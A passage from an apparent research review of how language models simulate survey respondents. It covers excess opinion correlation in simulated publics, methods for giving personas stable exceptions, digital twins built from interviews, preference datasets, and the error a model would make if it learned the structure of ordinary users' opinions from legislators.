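Random answers weaken correlations, so a researcher can always make an overly consistent simulated public look more realistic by adding noise. For two equally reliable questions, as for one question asked twice, the observed correlation is the correlation between people's lasting opinions multiplied by the reliability of their answers. If real people's lasting opinions on the two questions correlate at 0.3 and their answers have a reliability of 0.7, the observed correlation is 0.21. If simulated people's lasting opinions correlate at 0.6, the observed correlation at the same reliability is 0.42. Adding noise until reliability falls to 0.35 lowers it to 0.21, which matches real people. But the simulated people then contradict themselves much more than real people do, and their lasting opinions still correlate at 0.6.

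Something similar happened with Qwen. Bang and colleagues tried several common remedies, including a higher temperature (which makes a model's choices more random), the reminder about mixed views, and invented life stories. They compared each persona's consistency with that of real respondents who had answered the first survey again ten days later. The figures below are relative to real people, and are adjusted so that each party's average answers match those of a human sample.

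| Qwen's personas | Correlation between subjects | Retest reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 1.21 | 52% |
| Reminder about mixed views | 1.06 | 44% |
| Life story | 1.02 | 43% |
| Higher temperature | 0.86 | 34% |
| Plain description, made consistent | 1.66 | 94% |

Reliability was 33–59% of the human level across all the remedies. The plain personas were already unreliable, and most remedies made them even less reliable. When Bang and colleagues made the plain personas about as consistent as people, the excess correlation came back.

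Anyone using such a simulated public to track opinion would see changes that never happened. Real respondents switched sides on an issue in 8.1% of cases over the ten days. With the remedies, Qwen's personas switched in 15–18% of cases, although nothing had happened to them in between.

The trade-off depends on the model. Gemma puts most of the probability on one option, so raising the temperature changed little. Its plain personas were about as reliable as people, but their answers on different subjects were still twice as correlated as people's. GPT-6.1-Sol's personas were also at least as reliable as people. The low reliability therefore seems to come from sampling answers from some open models that spread probability widely across the options. The excess correlation appears in all three models.

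### Giving each persona stable exceptions

Real people differ from others in their party in lasting ways, and Bang and colleagues built this into their personas. Their method has five steps:

1. Assign the persona a level of political engagement. A quarter get a high level, 35% a middle level and 40% a low one, and a sentence in the prompt describes it.
2. Assign priorities for six broad values, such as tradition, security and personal success. Each is "not very", "somewhat" or "very" important, chosen at random.
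3. Assign departures from the party line on each subject. Highly engaged personas have none. Those in the middle group match their party on about half of subjects, and the least engaged on only a fifth.
4. Sharpen the answers, so that the persona usually gives the answer it leans toward.
5. Calibrate the answers, so that the simulated public matches published survey results.

The third step follows Converse's view that people who follow politics closely are the ones with tightly linked opinions. In one example, a strong Democrat in his thirties rarely follows politics. The prompt describes him as noticeably more conservative on taxes than most people who share his general politics, and noticeably more liberal on regulating banks. He holds both exceptions every time the model plays him. His mix of views resembles that of the user who wants both a tax cut and more childcare spending.

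Sharpening changes the probability $p_k$ of each option $k$ to

$$\tilde{p}_k \propto p_k^{1/\tau}$$

with $\tau = 0.15$. A persona that leaned 60 to 40 toward supporting a policy now supports it 94% of the time, and its chance of giving the same answer twice rises from 52% to 88%.

Calibration then changes as few answers as possible to match the results of a human sample. If 30% of simulated Democrats strongly support a policy but only 20% of real ones do, each "strongly support" answer has a one in three chance of being changed to the next option down. People at the more supportive end stay there, so most of the links between answers remain. This step needs only the overall results for each party, which pollsters routinely publish.

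### How well the exceptions work

On the first survey, Qwen's personas with stable exceptions reached 95% of human reliability. Their correlations between subjects were 1.10 times the human level, and two samples of real people differed by almost as much (1.06). When the questions were repeated, 7.4% of the personas' answers changed sides, close to the 8.1% among people.

A fair comparison with other methods has to hold reliability constant, because noise alone can bring a method's correlations closer to the human ones. Bang and colleagues therefore adjusted every method to 90% of human reliability where they could, then measured how far each method's full table of correlations was from the human one. Lower scores are better, and the "real people" column shows the error between two human samples. Scores are comparable only within a survey.

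| Survey and model | Real people | Stable exceptions | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion pieces, Qwen | 1.10 | 1.65 | 2.15 |
| Opinion pieces, Gemma | 1.10 | 1.70 | 2.16 |
| General Social Survey, Qwen | 0.72 | 1.11 | 1.36 |
| General Social Survey, Gemma | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1.39 |
| Federal spending, Qwen | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Federal spending, Gemma | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The new personas had the lowest error in all six cases, though the result for the last case is uncertain because they came first in only 76% of random half-samples. Bang and colleagues chose the settings on the first survey with Qwen and changed only the names of the subjects for the other five cases, so the method was not simply tuned to each survey.

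The improvement comes mainly from the stable exceptions. Without them, error on the first survey rose to 1.85 for Qwen and 2.36 for Gemma. Error was also much higher when all the added traits were replaced with irrelevant ones, such as hobbies and routines, so a longer prompt alone isn't enough to reduce it.

Linking departures from the party to low engagement mattered less. On the first survey, giving every persona the same tendency to depart from its party slightly lowered the error but also reduced reliability. The link to engagement helped more on the federal spending survey, where removing it cut Qwen's correlations between subjects to 58% of the human level.

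The method also assumes, as Achen argued in the debate over unstable opinions, that people who rarely follow politics have unusual but lasting views. It doesn't allow for non-attitudes, where people answer without having a real opinion. Bang and colleagues support this assumption with their data, in which independents gave more stable answers than strong partisans (retest correlations of 0.75 and 0.65). But party loyalty is a poor measure of political engagement, and Freeder and colleagues found much less stable opinions among people who didn't know where the parties stood. If that finding is right, some of the simulated citizens' opinions are now too stable.

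### What it leaves wrong

The errors are still much larger than those between two samples of real people. Gemma's personas also became too stable, changing sides in 0.4% of cases on the first survey.

Stable exceptions cut GPT-6.1-Sol's error from 3.91 to 2.47 when calibration used only overall survey results, but raised it from 1.91 to 2.22 when calibration used results by party. The model applied each exception to every question on the subject, so a persona described as conservative on taxes gave conservative answers to all the tax questions. Correlations within a subject were then about twice the human level.

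Stating a persona's exceptions on some subjects also did little to make Qwen's answers on other subjects less consistent. In one test, Bang and colleagues stated where a persona departed from its party on climate, finance and infrastructure, but not on veterans' care or taxes. Qwen's answers on the two unstated subjects were still 1.53 times as correlated with its other answers as people's were, compared with 1.55 for plain personas. A person who breaks with their party on three issues will probably break with it on a fourth, but Qwen's answers barely reflected this. An assistant with the same weakness would still predict the party's position on every other issue, even with a user's three unusual opinions on record.

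The personas also overreacted to news. A news story about a subject changed real people's support for spending on it by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. Support changed by 0.64 among Qwen's plain personas and by 0.39 to 0.48 among those with stable exceptions.

The method's main limit for personalization is that its exceptions are random. The young Democrat is based on a real respondent, but nobody checked whether that respondent is conservative on taxes. The method can make a simulated population more realistic without improving a guess about any one person.

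### Europeans, philosophers and employees

American party labels alone don't explain the excess consistency. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) matched 14,000 personas to real respondents from 28 countries in the European Social Survey. Each persona had 31 attributes, including 21 answers about personal values, but no party or ideology. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration, climate and religion. Each question was asked in a separate call so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

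The attributes explained 19% of the variation in real people's answers. In the simulated answers, they explained variation equal to 62% of that human total with Gemini and 47% with GPT-5-mini, or 3.2 and 2.4 times as much. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination, because the description determines the simulated answer far more than it determines the real person's answer.

They also estimated how many independent dimensions the 15 answers covered. The usual formula for this, the participation ratio, can be written as

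$$\text{dimensions} = \frac{15}{1 + 14\,\overline{r^2}}$$

where $\overline{r^2}$ is the average squared correlation between two questions. It gives 15 if all the answers are unrelated and 1 if they all move together. Real people had 9.7 dimensions, Gemini's personas 5.0 and GPT-5-mini's 5.3. Working backward, a typical correlation was about 0.20 among people and 0.36 to 0.38 in the simulations, so nearly twice as strong. That is within the range Bang and colleagues found with different surveys and models.

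Simulated answers were close to what a typical person with the same profile would say, but they correlated only weakly with the matched person's actual answers (0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini). When GPT-5-mini played 1,000 of the personas three times each, its answers varied between runs only 12% as much as answers vary among real people with similar profiles.

The models also relied heavily on whichever attribute was closest in meaning to the question. On personal responsibility for climate change, how much a person cared about nature accounted for 62% of what was predictable in GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 25% in people's. For real people, the country they lived in mattered more. Almost all the simulated Europeans also followed politics. GPT-5-mini made 89% of them "quite interested", compared with 33% of real respondents, and hardly any had no interest at all, compared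 with a fifth of real people. If constraint rises with attention to politics, a public this attentive should also be more consistent, but Suchecki and Florès did not test this.

*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared a much larger set of models, 28 in all, with the American 2024 General Social Survey on 52 questions. It also found substantially higher constraint in the simulated publics than in the real one. The simulated opinions were too concentrated on the main dimension and lacked the secondary ones. Secondary dimensions matter for prediction, as the second dimension in Lauderdale and colleagues' data showed.

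The problem also appears when models simulate experts. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, gave seven models details about 277 professional philosophers, such as their specialties and where they did their PhDs, and had the models play them. In a survey of 1,785 real philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favor Aristotle's account of practical reason. In the simulations, the average difference was 69 points. Simulated specialists in the philosophy of biology were also more likely to favor a biological view of personal identity, a link that was not significant in the survey.

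Six dimensions captured 28–34% of the variation among the simulated philosophers and 22% among the real ones. These figures are less certain than the survey results above, because the 277 real philosophers left 81% of the questions unanswered. But they suggest that a model may also exaggerate how consistent public intellectuals are, even though experts' opinions on their own subjects are probably more tightly linked than most people's.

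The pattern also appears outside politics and philosophy. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had 37 models answer 68 questions from work psychology, on topics such as engagement and performance. Traits that are distinct in real employees merged into one, so simulated respondents who scored well on one scale tended to score well on all of them. On a measure of how closely the correlations matched those in real data, where higher is better, the best language model scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, a simple statistical method that generates artificial answers from a given set of correlations, scored 0.95.

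### Do more detailed descriptions help?

Describing a person to a model doesn't reliably bring its answers closer to that person's. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models matched US respondents' answers to 31 World Values Survey questions, with and without a description of eight of each respondent's demographic attributes. The descriptions did not clearly improve the match overall and often made it worse. The match changed little on most questions, but errors grew on a few questions and for some underrepresented groups. The study tested only two small models, so the result may not hold for current ones.

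Chen and colleagues tested stronger models against a more useful baseline, a table of the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. None of the four models predicted individuals' answers better than the table did. On the US questions, the best model matched the table's accuracy of 59%. On questions about values in 63 countries, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table.

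Richer descriptions could still help if they contain facts that distinguish people from one another. But Suchecki and Florès warn that extra detail may make simulated answers more predictable without capturing what is individual about the person. Their own descriptions were unusually detailed, yet the models still relied on a few attributes. When Suchecki and Florès removed the most influential attribute, the models on 13 of the 15 questions relied on the second most influential instead.

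### Results that point the other way

*Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (Ma and Powell, 2025) found that GPT-4o could recreate the correlations between people's attitudes, even on dissimilar topics. This could be consistent with the other findings, though they seem to conflict, because a model may correctly predict which opinions go together in a population and still exaggerate the links when it plays one person. For example, if the real correlations for three pairs of opinions are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, a model that produces 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 has the right pattern but twice the strength. For personalization, the strength matters as much as the pattern, because it determines how far one remark should change the model's other guesses.

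*Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) reports that simulated physicists and philosophers of science held views very similar to those of real ones. Average agreement with each statement differed by about 8–9%, and the spread of answers was 12–15% smaller than among people. These results are encouraging about averages and fairly encouraging about variety, but neither measure tests whether each simulated person combines opinions the way real people do.

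The evidence on variety is also more mixed than the evidence on correlations. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that simulated people's answers varied less than real people's on all 27 questions from the World Values Survey, and didn't vary at all on eight of them. In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), over 95% of simulated people gave the same answer about abortion in 80% of demographic subgroups, while real people agreed that closely in 40% of subgroups. But Suchecki and Florès found that Gemini's answers varied more than people's on six of 15 questions, including trust in others and obedience to authority. The extra variation followed the descriptions of the simulated people, so their answers were still too predictable from those descriptions.

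### Possible causes

Some of the excess is simple arithmetic. If ideology accounts for 14% of the variation in people's answers, two typical answers should correlate at about 0.14. Now let a model keep the ideological part but only a third of the rest. The correlation becomes

$$\frac{0.14}{0.14 + 0.86/3} \approx 0.33$$

which is more than twice as high, although the model hasn't exaggerated the role of ideology at all. If it keeps a fifth of the rest, the correlation is 0.45. In the European data, Gemini kept about a third of the variation that the descriptions didn't explain, and GPT-5-mini less than a fifth. Much of the excess consistency could therefore come from giving the typical answer for a profile and leaving out what makes each person different.

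It is unknown why models make simulated citizens too consistent. The training text may be partly responsible. People who write about politics online probably follow it more closely than most, and their opinions should be more consistent, so a model may have been trained on far more text from consistent partisans than from people with mixed views. This is plausible, but none of these researchers tested it by changing a model's training text.

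Preference training may also make simulated citizens too consistent. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* reports that simulated populations were less varied after models were trained on human or AI preferences than before. One of its two tests was about the colors people associate with words, which is far from political opinion. A more relevant test would be to give a model Bang and colleagues' survey questions before and after preference training. If the excess correlation was already present before that training, the training could not be its only cause.

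### Adding data from public figures

None of these researchers trained a model on public figures' preferences, so they did not measure whether such data would make simulated citizens more consistent. But the models already overestimate how much party reveals about a voter. Training on senators' records would reinforce this error, because senators' opinions do follow a party line on most issues.

In the closest experiment, Shi and Haupt trained Llama 3.1 8B on preference pairs made from philosophers' answers to an earlier survey. Training brought the overall strength of the correlations between answers closer to the human pattern, which suggests that data from real people can correct some of the excess. It also made the answers less varied, and on 15 questions every simulated philosopher gave the same answer. The philosophers in the training data resembled the ones the model then simulated,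 whereas training on senators' data would produce correlations that are too strong for most users.

The same tendency may affect WikiPersona's labels, since GPT-4 produced them by role-playing the famous people. For example, Halle Berry's ketogenic diet is the fact about her that is closest in meaning to a question about food. If GPT-4 relied on such facts as heavily as the newer models did in the European survey, it chose the ketogenic answer more often than Berry would.

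## How well can models learn the preferences of ordinary people?

A language model can predict many of an ordinary person's opinions if it is given enough information about that person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. A model given someone's interview and more than 200 of their survey answers correctly predicted 73% of their answers to other questions. Participants repeated 80% of their own answers two weeks later. A model given only a few demographic facts and the person's politics got 60% right, about the same as always guessing the most common answer.

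The questions covered subjects such as religion, work and government spending. There is much less data on which AI answers ordinary people prefer, and some of it is unstable.

### What the datasets record about each person

PRISM contains 8,011 conversations from 1,500 people, or about five each. People chose their own topics, so the conversations are realistic, but two people rarely rated answers to the same question. If older users mostly ask about health, a model trained on PRISM could learn what older users ask about instead of what they like. Castricato and colleagues assigned prompts from PRISM to their invented users at random to avoid this problem.

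In PluriHarms, a 2026 dataset with nearly the opposite design, about 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer the same kinds of prompts, with many of them rating the same prompts as one another. They also reported their politics, religion and other traits. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses both datasets to test whether people's ratings are stable.

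Questionnaires collect more about each person but nothing about AI answers. For *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia and colleagues, 2025), 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions in four waves, which took them 2.4 hours on average. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) counts 279 questions from personality tests, 85 that measure cognitive abilities, 48 from behavioral economics and 40 about pricing, with the rest covering demographics and economic preferences. The fourth wave repeats earlier questions, so researchers can check how consistent each person's answers are.

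The largest collection contains personality questionnaires from 307,313 volunteers. In *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yang and Zhang (2024) used it to test how well a language model can learn from a person's answers to 120 questions and predict their answers to 300. The longer questionnaire includes the shorter one, which probably makes the test easier. To keep the test small, Zhu and colleagues sorted everyone into 300 clusters and chose the person closest to the center of each. Like the celebrities in WikiPersona, these people are clear examples of a type. Someone with an unusual combination of traits would be far from every center and probably be left out.

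Invented users come with far more preference data. Each of Castricato and colleagues' 1,586 personas has 200 preference pairs. To make a pair, GPT-4 answered a prompt without knowing about the persona and then rewrote the answer to suit the persona's values. Castricato and colleagues assumed that the persona would prefer the rewritten answer. When GPT-4 later played the personas, it agreed with this assumption 96% of the time.

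Castricato and colleagues also asked 80 people to imitate 20 of the personas and choose between answers. Agreement between GPT-4's choices and theirs was mostly at a kappa of 0.6 to 0.8. As with the benchmarks whose judges all read the same profile, this agreement doesn't show what a real person would choose.

Zollo and colleagues have the most complete data, because their simulated users score eight answers to each of 10,402 prompts. These users also disagree with each other more than users based on written descriptions do. Among 1,000 of them, the most popular answer won a majority on only about half of the prompts. When a reward model judged answers on behalf of 1,000 written personas, the figure was close to 90%. But each simulated user is a fixed formula that always gives the same answer the same score, so testing a method on them doesn't show how it handles people who contradict themselves.

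### Ratings that change

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for PRISM participants who had rated nearly the same thing more than once. They found 683 pairs of near-identical prompts, and in 136 of them (19.9%) the person's two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated the same correct answer about burying a geocache at 89 and then at 15.

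The 19.9% is hard to interpret because only 65 of the 136 pairs had the same AI answer both times. In the other 71, the person saw two different answers, so liking one more than the other isn't inconsistent. To correct the rate, we would also need to know how many of all 683 pairs had identical answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs. This median can be much higher than the pooled rate of 19.9% because it counts every person equally, however many pairs they have. Suppose one person is inconsistent on 8 of 80 pairs, and four others are each inconsistent on 3 of 5. The pooled rate is 20 out of 100, or 20%, but the median person is inconsistent on 60% of their pairs.

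Here, however, the two figures probably come from different sets of pairs. A robustness check with the same similarity threshold has a pooled rate of 54.9%, close to the median, and covers 43,933 pairs, or about 31 for each of the 1,396 people who could be tested. If each of a person's five or so conversations opened with four answers to rate, those answers alone would give about 32 pairs per person. So most of the larger set may be pairs of answers to the same prompt. If so, the 56.4% mainly shows that people like some answers more than others.

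For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, four as errors such as not reading the answer, and one as a real but unsettled view. Because they selected these pairs for being inconsistent, the shares can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are in PRISM.

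The classification also depended heavily on the content. The researchers classified all 18 pairs about greetings, thanks and similar remarks as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference that would explain the ratings. That is reasonable, but assistants have little need to personalize greetings. Only four pairs concerned contested values, and three of those looked more like the mixed considerations that Zaller and Feldman described. For example, one person gave ratings of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another.

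PluriHarms gives a cleaner estimate, though only for judgments of harm. It included three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, and a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases. The rate was 11% for harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives and 42% for requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, where one person rated one version 100 and the other 0.

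### Are some people simply less consistent?

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether age, education, income, politics, religion, psychological traits and several other characteristics predicted who gave inconsistent ratings in PluriHarms. None was a useful predictor, and the result was similar in PRISM. If only sophisticated people had real preferences, traits such as education should have predicted inconsistency. In PluriHarms, about half of the variation that these characteristics left unexplained came from the subject of the prompts, and only about a tenth came from differences between people.

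This is evidence against a simple division between people with real preferences and people who answer at random, but the test has two weaknesses. It didn't use repeated ratings. It also measured how much a person's ratings varied within a topic, compared with their ratings of randomly chosen prompts, so someone who considers one privacy request harmless and another dangerous would get a high inconsistency score without contradicting themselves.

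The traits also didn't include knowledge of the subject, which may matter more than education. Similarly, in Freeder and colleagues' study, knowing the parties' positions mattered more than general political knowledge.

Removing inconsistent raters could bias the data. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. When Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters, using only the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A developer who filters out inconsistent raters may therefore train a stricter model.

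### Scoring a model against a person's own consistency

Since people contradict themselves, Park and colleagues compare a model's accuracy with how often people repeat their own answers:

$$\text{adjusted accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of the person's answers that the model predicts}}{\text{share of those answers that the person repeats}}$$

Suppose a model predicts 72% of the answers of someone who gives the same answer 90% of the time when asked again, and 54% of the answers of someone who does so 60% of the time. Dividing the model's accuracy by each person's consistency gives adjusted scores of 0.80 and 0.90. The model has a lower raw score for the second person but comes closer to that person's own consistency.

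An adjusted score can exceed 1, because a person's second answer is as noisy as the first, whereas a model could learn to predict the answer the person usually gives. If people answer a yes-or-no question the same way twice 79.5% of the time, and all lean equally strongly toward one answer or the other, a model that always predicted each person's usual answer would be right 88% of the time, giving it an adjusted score of 1.11.

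Adjusted scores can also make weak predictions look good. In Park and colleagues' sample, guessing the most common answer for everyone was right 59.3% of the time, while people repeated 79.5% of their own answers when asked again. Guessing this way therefore gets an adjusted score of about 0.75 without using any information about individuals.

### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 people

An AI system conducted the interviews, reading questions aloud and choosing when to follow up. People told it their life stories and talked about work, money, health, religion and politics. Each transcript was about 6,500 words long. Participants then took the General Social Survey and a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in short experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

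Park and colleagues first used GPT-4o to imitate these people, and the newest version of their study uses Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows its accuracy on 150 survey questions. The model never saw the person's answer to the question it was predicting, and the researchers left out 27 other questions that the interview had covered almost word for word. (Three of the authors have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behavior.)

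| What the model knew about the person | Raw accuracy | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (most common answer) | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 0.76 |
| Age, gender, race, ideology and party | 60.4% | 0.77 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.88 |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.88 |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| *The person's own answers two weeks later* | 79.5% | 1 |

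Interviews and survey answers each improved accuracy by about nine points over demographics. Together they closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy achieved with demographics and people's own consistency.

The self-descriptions were almost useless for this task. People described themselves as they might to a stranger, with details such as where they lived, who was in their family and what they enjoyed. An assistant might easily store a note like this about a user, and it would help the assistant suggest a restaurant but apparently not guess the user's opinions.

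Information about the person made more difference than the choice of model. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 added about four percentage points, whatever information the model had about the person. GPT-4o got 68.3% right when given interviews and survey answers, compared with 60.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 when given demographics. In a smaller test with 50 people, GPT-6.1 Sol did as well as Claude Opus 5.5 when both were given interviews.

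### Which information helped?

Survey answers were more useful for predicting opinions, and interviews for predicting facts about people's lives. For political attitudes, the average kappa between the model's predictions and people's answers was 0.16 when the model was given only demographics, 0.28 with the interview, 0.36 with survey answers and 0.41 with both. The kappa between people's own answers two weeks apart was 0.56.

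Survey answers had an advantage because they included responses to closely related questions. To predict whether someone thought sex before marriage was wrong, for instance, the model could use their answer about sex between teenagers. An assistant will rarely have such a close match for a user's next question.

In the interviews, people directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten. For another four in ten, the model could infer the answer from something they said. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

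When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of the interview transcript, the model's accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. When they replaced the transcript with a bullet-point summary, accuracy was 68.7%. So a short record of what a user has said may work nearly as well as the full history, if the user has talked about relevant subjects.

### Learning a person's exceptions

To serve someone with unusual opinions, a model has to predict where that person differs from others in their demographic group. Park and colleagues tested this by comparing each simulation of a person with one given only demographic information. When the simulation given interview and survey answers disagreed with the demographic one, it matched the real person 64% of the time, while the demographic one was right only about a quarter of the time.

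When given a self-description, the model also made predictions that differed from the demographic prediction, but these were right only 39% of the time, compared with 42% for the demographic prediction in the same cases.

Even the model given the most information relied too heavily on ideology, although much less than one given only demographics. Across 92 questions on political and social attitudes, real people's answers had an average correlation of 0.26 with their ideology. The simulated answers had a correlation of 0.57 when the model was given only demographics and 0.38 when it was also given the interview and survey answers. Correlations between pairs of survey questions also fell, from 2.83 to 1.74 times the human level.

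Some of this excess again comes from leaving out the unpredictable part of people's answers. Park and colleagues also trained decision trees, a standard statistical method, on the survey answers. The trees' predictions for different questions were still 1.45 times as correlated with each other as people's answers were. This suggests that much of the excess in the best-informed simulation isn't specific to language models.

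More information didn't help the model predict what people did in the economic games, where they decided, for instance, how much money to give a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. With the interview and survey answers, the model was also poor at predicting who would be more generous than others. Within each game, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.11 with people's choices, compared with 0.44 between people's own choices two weeks apart.

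Choosing between two AI answers is partly a matter of opinion and partly a decision made in the moment, so it is uncertain whether interviews would improve predictions of those choices as much as they improved predictions of survey answers. Dong and colleagues' test on PRISM is closer to this task, but PRISM has few repeated choices to use in adjusting GPT-4's accuracy.

### Training on other ordinary people

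In the main test, Claude used its general knowledge and hadn't trained on other participants' answers. Park and colleagues also tested methods that had trained on those answers, including decision trees. For each question, the trees learned how other participants' answers to it were related to the rest of their survey answers. With 25 participants to learn from, they were right 57.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing the most common answer. With 200, they reached 69.8%, slightly more than Claude achieved from survey answers, and with about 840 they reached 72.6%.

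The same kind of training also improved a language model. Given a person's interview and survey answers, the open model Qwen3.5-27B correctly predicted 69.0% of answers before training and 75.2% afterward, the best result in the study. Training on other participants also brought the correlations between its simulated answers closer to the human level than Claude's were. When Park and colleagues gave Qwen only demographics and trained it in the same way, it reached 62.2%. It needed both other people's answers, which taught it how opinions usually go together, and the person's own statements, which showed where that person differed.

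This is the most encouraging result for personalization because it shows that a model can learn from a moderate number of ordinary people and apply what it learned to others. But the trained model had seen other people's answers to the same survey questions, so the test doesn't show how well it would handle new questions. Park and colleagues also didn't train a model on public figures' answers, which would have shown whether a model learns the same things from them.

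### Digital twins and unfamiliar questions

A digital twin is a simulation of one real person, built from that person's answers. *Synthetic Personalities* reports that twins built from Twin-2K-500 had a raw accuracy of about 0.72 and an adjusted accuracy of 0.88. Park and colleagues got the same adjusted score from survey answers, although the questions were different.

The twins did worse when researchers tried them on new subjects. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2025) put a person's questions and answers into the model's prompt and tested the twins on 19 new studies. According to Park and colleagues' summary, twins with the full set of answers were barely better than twins with only demographics. Their responses also stayed closer to the answers the model would give with no information about anyone, and they tended to be more knowledgeable and rational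 than the people they represented.

This disappointing result may have occurred because the 500 answers often had little to do with the new studies. Park and colleagues similarly warn that an interview about fashion wouldn't be worth conducting if the task concerned exercise. Detailed information about a user's politics may therefore be of little help in predicting how they like a recipe explained. The use of older models is probably not the main reason for the result, because interviews and survey answers improved even GPT-4o's accuracy by about 12 points in Park and colleagues' study.

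### Who was easiest to predict?

The model was least accurate for people who hadn't finished high school and people with household incomes under $10,000, whatever information it had. When it had the interviews, with or without survey answers, it was also less accurate for moderates than for liberals and conservatives. The people it predicted best were therefore more like senators, who are usually well educated, well paid and clearly liberal or conservative.

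Part of the difference arises because the groups that were hardest to predict also changed their own answers most over the two weeks. The accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted education groups fell from 6.9 points to 2.7 when the model had the interview and survey answers instead of only demographics. People's own consistency differed by 3.5 points. These figures are rough because only about 24 people in the sample hadn't finished high school.

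The study's main results also leave out people who didn't return for the second survey. Park and colleagues interviewed 415 people who have no recorded second survey. With full information, the model predicted 68.3% of their answers, compared with 72.8% for those who returned. Nobody can calculate an adjusted score for the 415, because that requires a second set of answers. These 415 people also did worse on questions that checked whether they understood the economic games, so some may have been less attentive. For the same reason, the 530 people who returned for the PRISM follow-up may be easier to predict than the other 970.

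## What errors follow from benchmarks based on public figures?

A model that learned from state legislators how closely opinions follow ideology would predict ordinary Americans' opinions badly, even if it knew each person's ideology exactly. No one seems to have published a test of a personalized model trained on public figures and then used on ordinary users, so the size of this error has to be calculated. Other likely errors have been measured in assistants that remember their users, but not in models trained on public figures.

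### Legislators' weights on citizens' opinions

Lauderdale and colleagues estimate that ideology explains 55% of the variation in legislators' answers and 15% in citizens'. If opinions and ideology both have a variance of 1 within each group, the best weight on ideology for predicting an opinion is the square root of the share it explains, which is 0.74 for legislators and 0.39 for citizens. A citizen who is one standard deviation more conservative than average will therefore be about 0.39 standard deviations more conservative on a typical issue, but a model trained on legislators would predict 0.74.

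If the right weight is $\lambda$ and the model uses $w$, the variance of its errors is

$$(w - \lambda)^2 + (1 - \lambda^2)$$

For citizens, the model's mean squared error is (0.74 − 0.39)² + 0.85, or about 0.98. Guessing the average for everyone would give an error of 1, so the model explains about 2% of the variation. With the right weight, 0.39, it would explain 15%.

The formula also implies that a weight more than twice the right one is worse than ignoring ideology altogether. Citizens as a whole are just on the safe side of that line, but those who know less about politics are not. The table uses the shares for the more and less knowledgeable halves of the public. (Each half has its own ideological dimension, so the rows don't average out.)

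| Group | Right weight | Explained with the right weight | Explained with legislators' weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| All citizens | 0.39 | 15% | 2% |
| More knowledgeable half | 0.48 | 23% | 16% |
| Less knowledgeable half | 0.35 | 12% | −4% |

These figures depend on three assumptions. One is that the model knows each person's ideology exactly, but an assistant more often has only a single remark to go on. Two typical opinions correlate at about 0.55 among legislators and 0.15 among citizens, so a model trained on legislators would put a weight of 0.55 on the remark. Its error variance for citizens would be (0.55 − 0.15)² + (1 − 0.15²), or about 1.14, compared with 1 if it ignored the remark.

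The second assumption, that each group has its own standardized scale, may overstate the model's error. Legislators are probably more spread out ideologically than citizens. If they were 2.6 times as spread out and nothing else differed, a single weight on a common scale would be right for both groups, and the model would explain the full 15%. But predictions from a single remark would not improve, because the weight there is the correlation between two opinions, which would still be 0.55 among legislators.

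Third, the calculation leaves out any further learning from the user. A model that keeps adjusting to the user's choices could correct its early errors.

An accuracy score may not show this error at all. If a model predicts only which side of an issue a person is on, and does so from ideology alone, both weights produce the same guess, which is right about 62% of the time for citizens. But the model's confidence differs. For a citizen one standard deviation to the right, the legislators' pattern gives an 87% chance of a conservative answer, while the true chance is about 66%. This overconfidence does harm when ideology conflicts with other evidence, such as something the user said last week.

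### Reading too much into one remark

A user might say that taxes are too high and later ask about childcare. If the user is one standard deviation to the right on taxes, a model trained on legislators would estimate about a 74% chance that they hold a conservative view on childcare. Among citizens, the chance would be about 56%, assuming taxes and childcare are as closely linked as a typical pair of issues.

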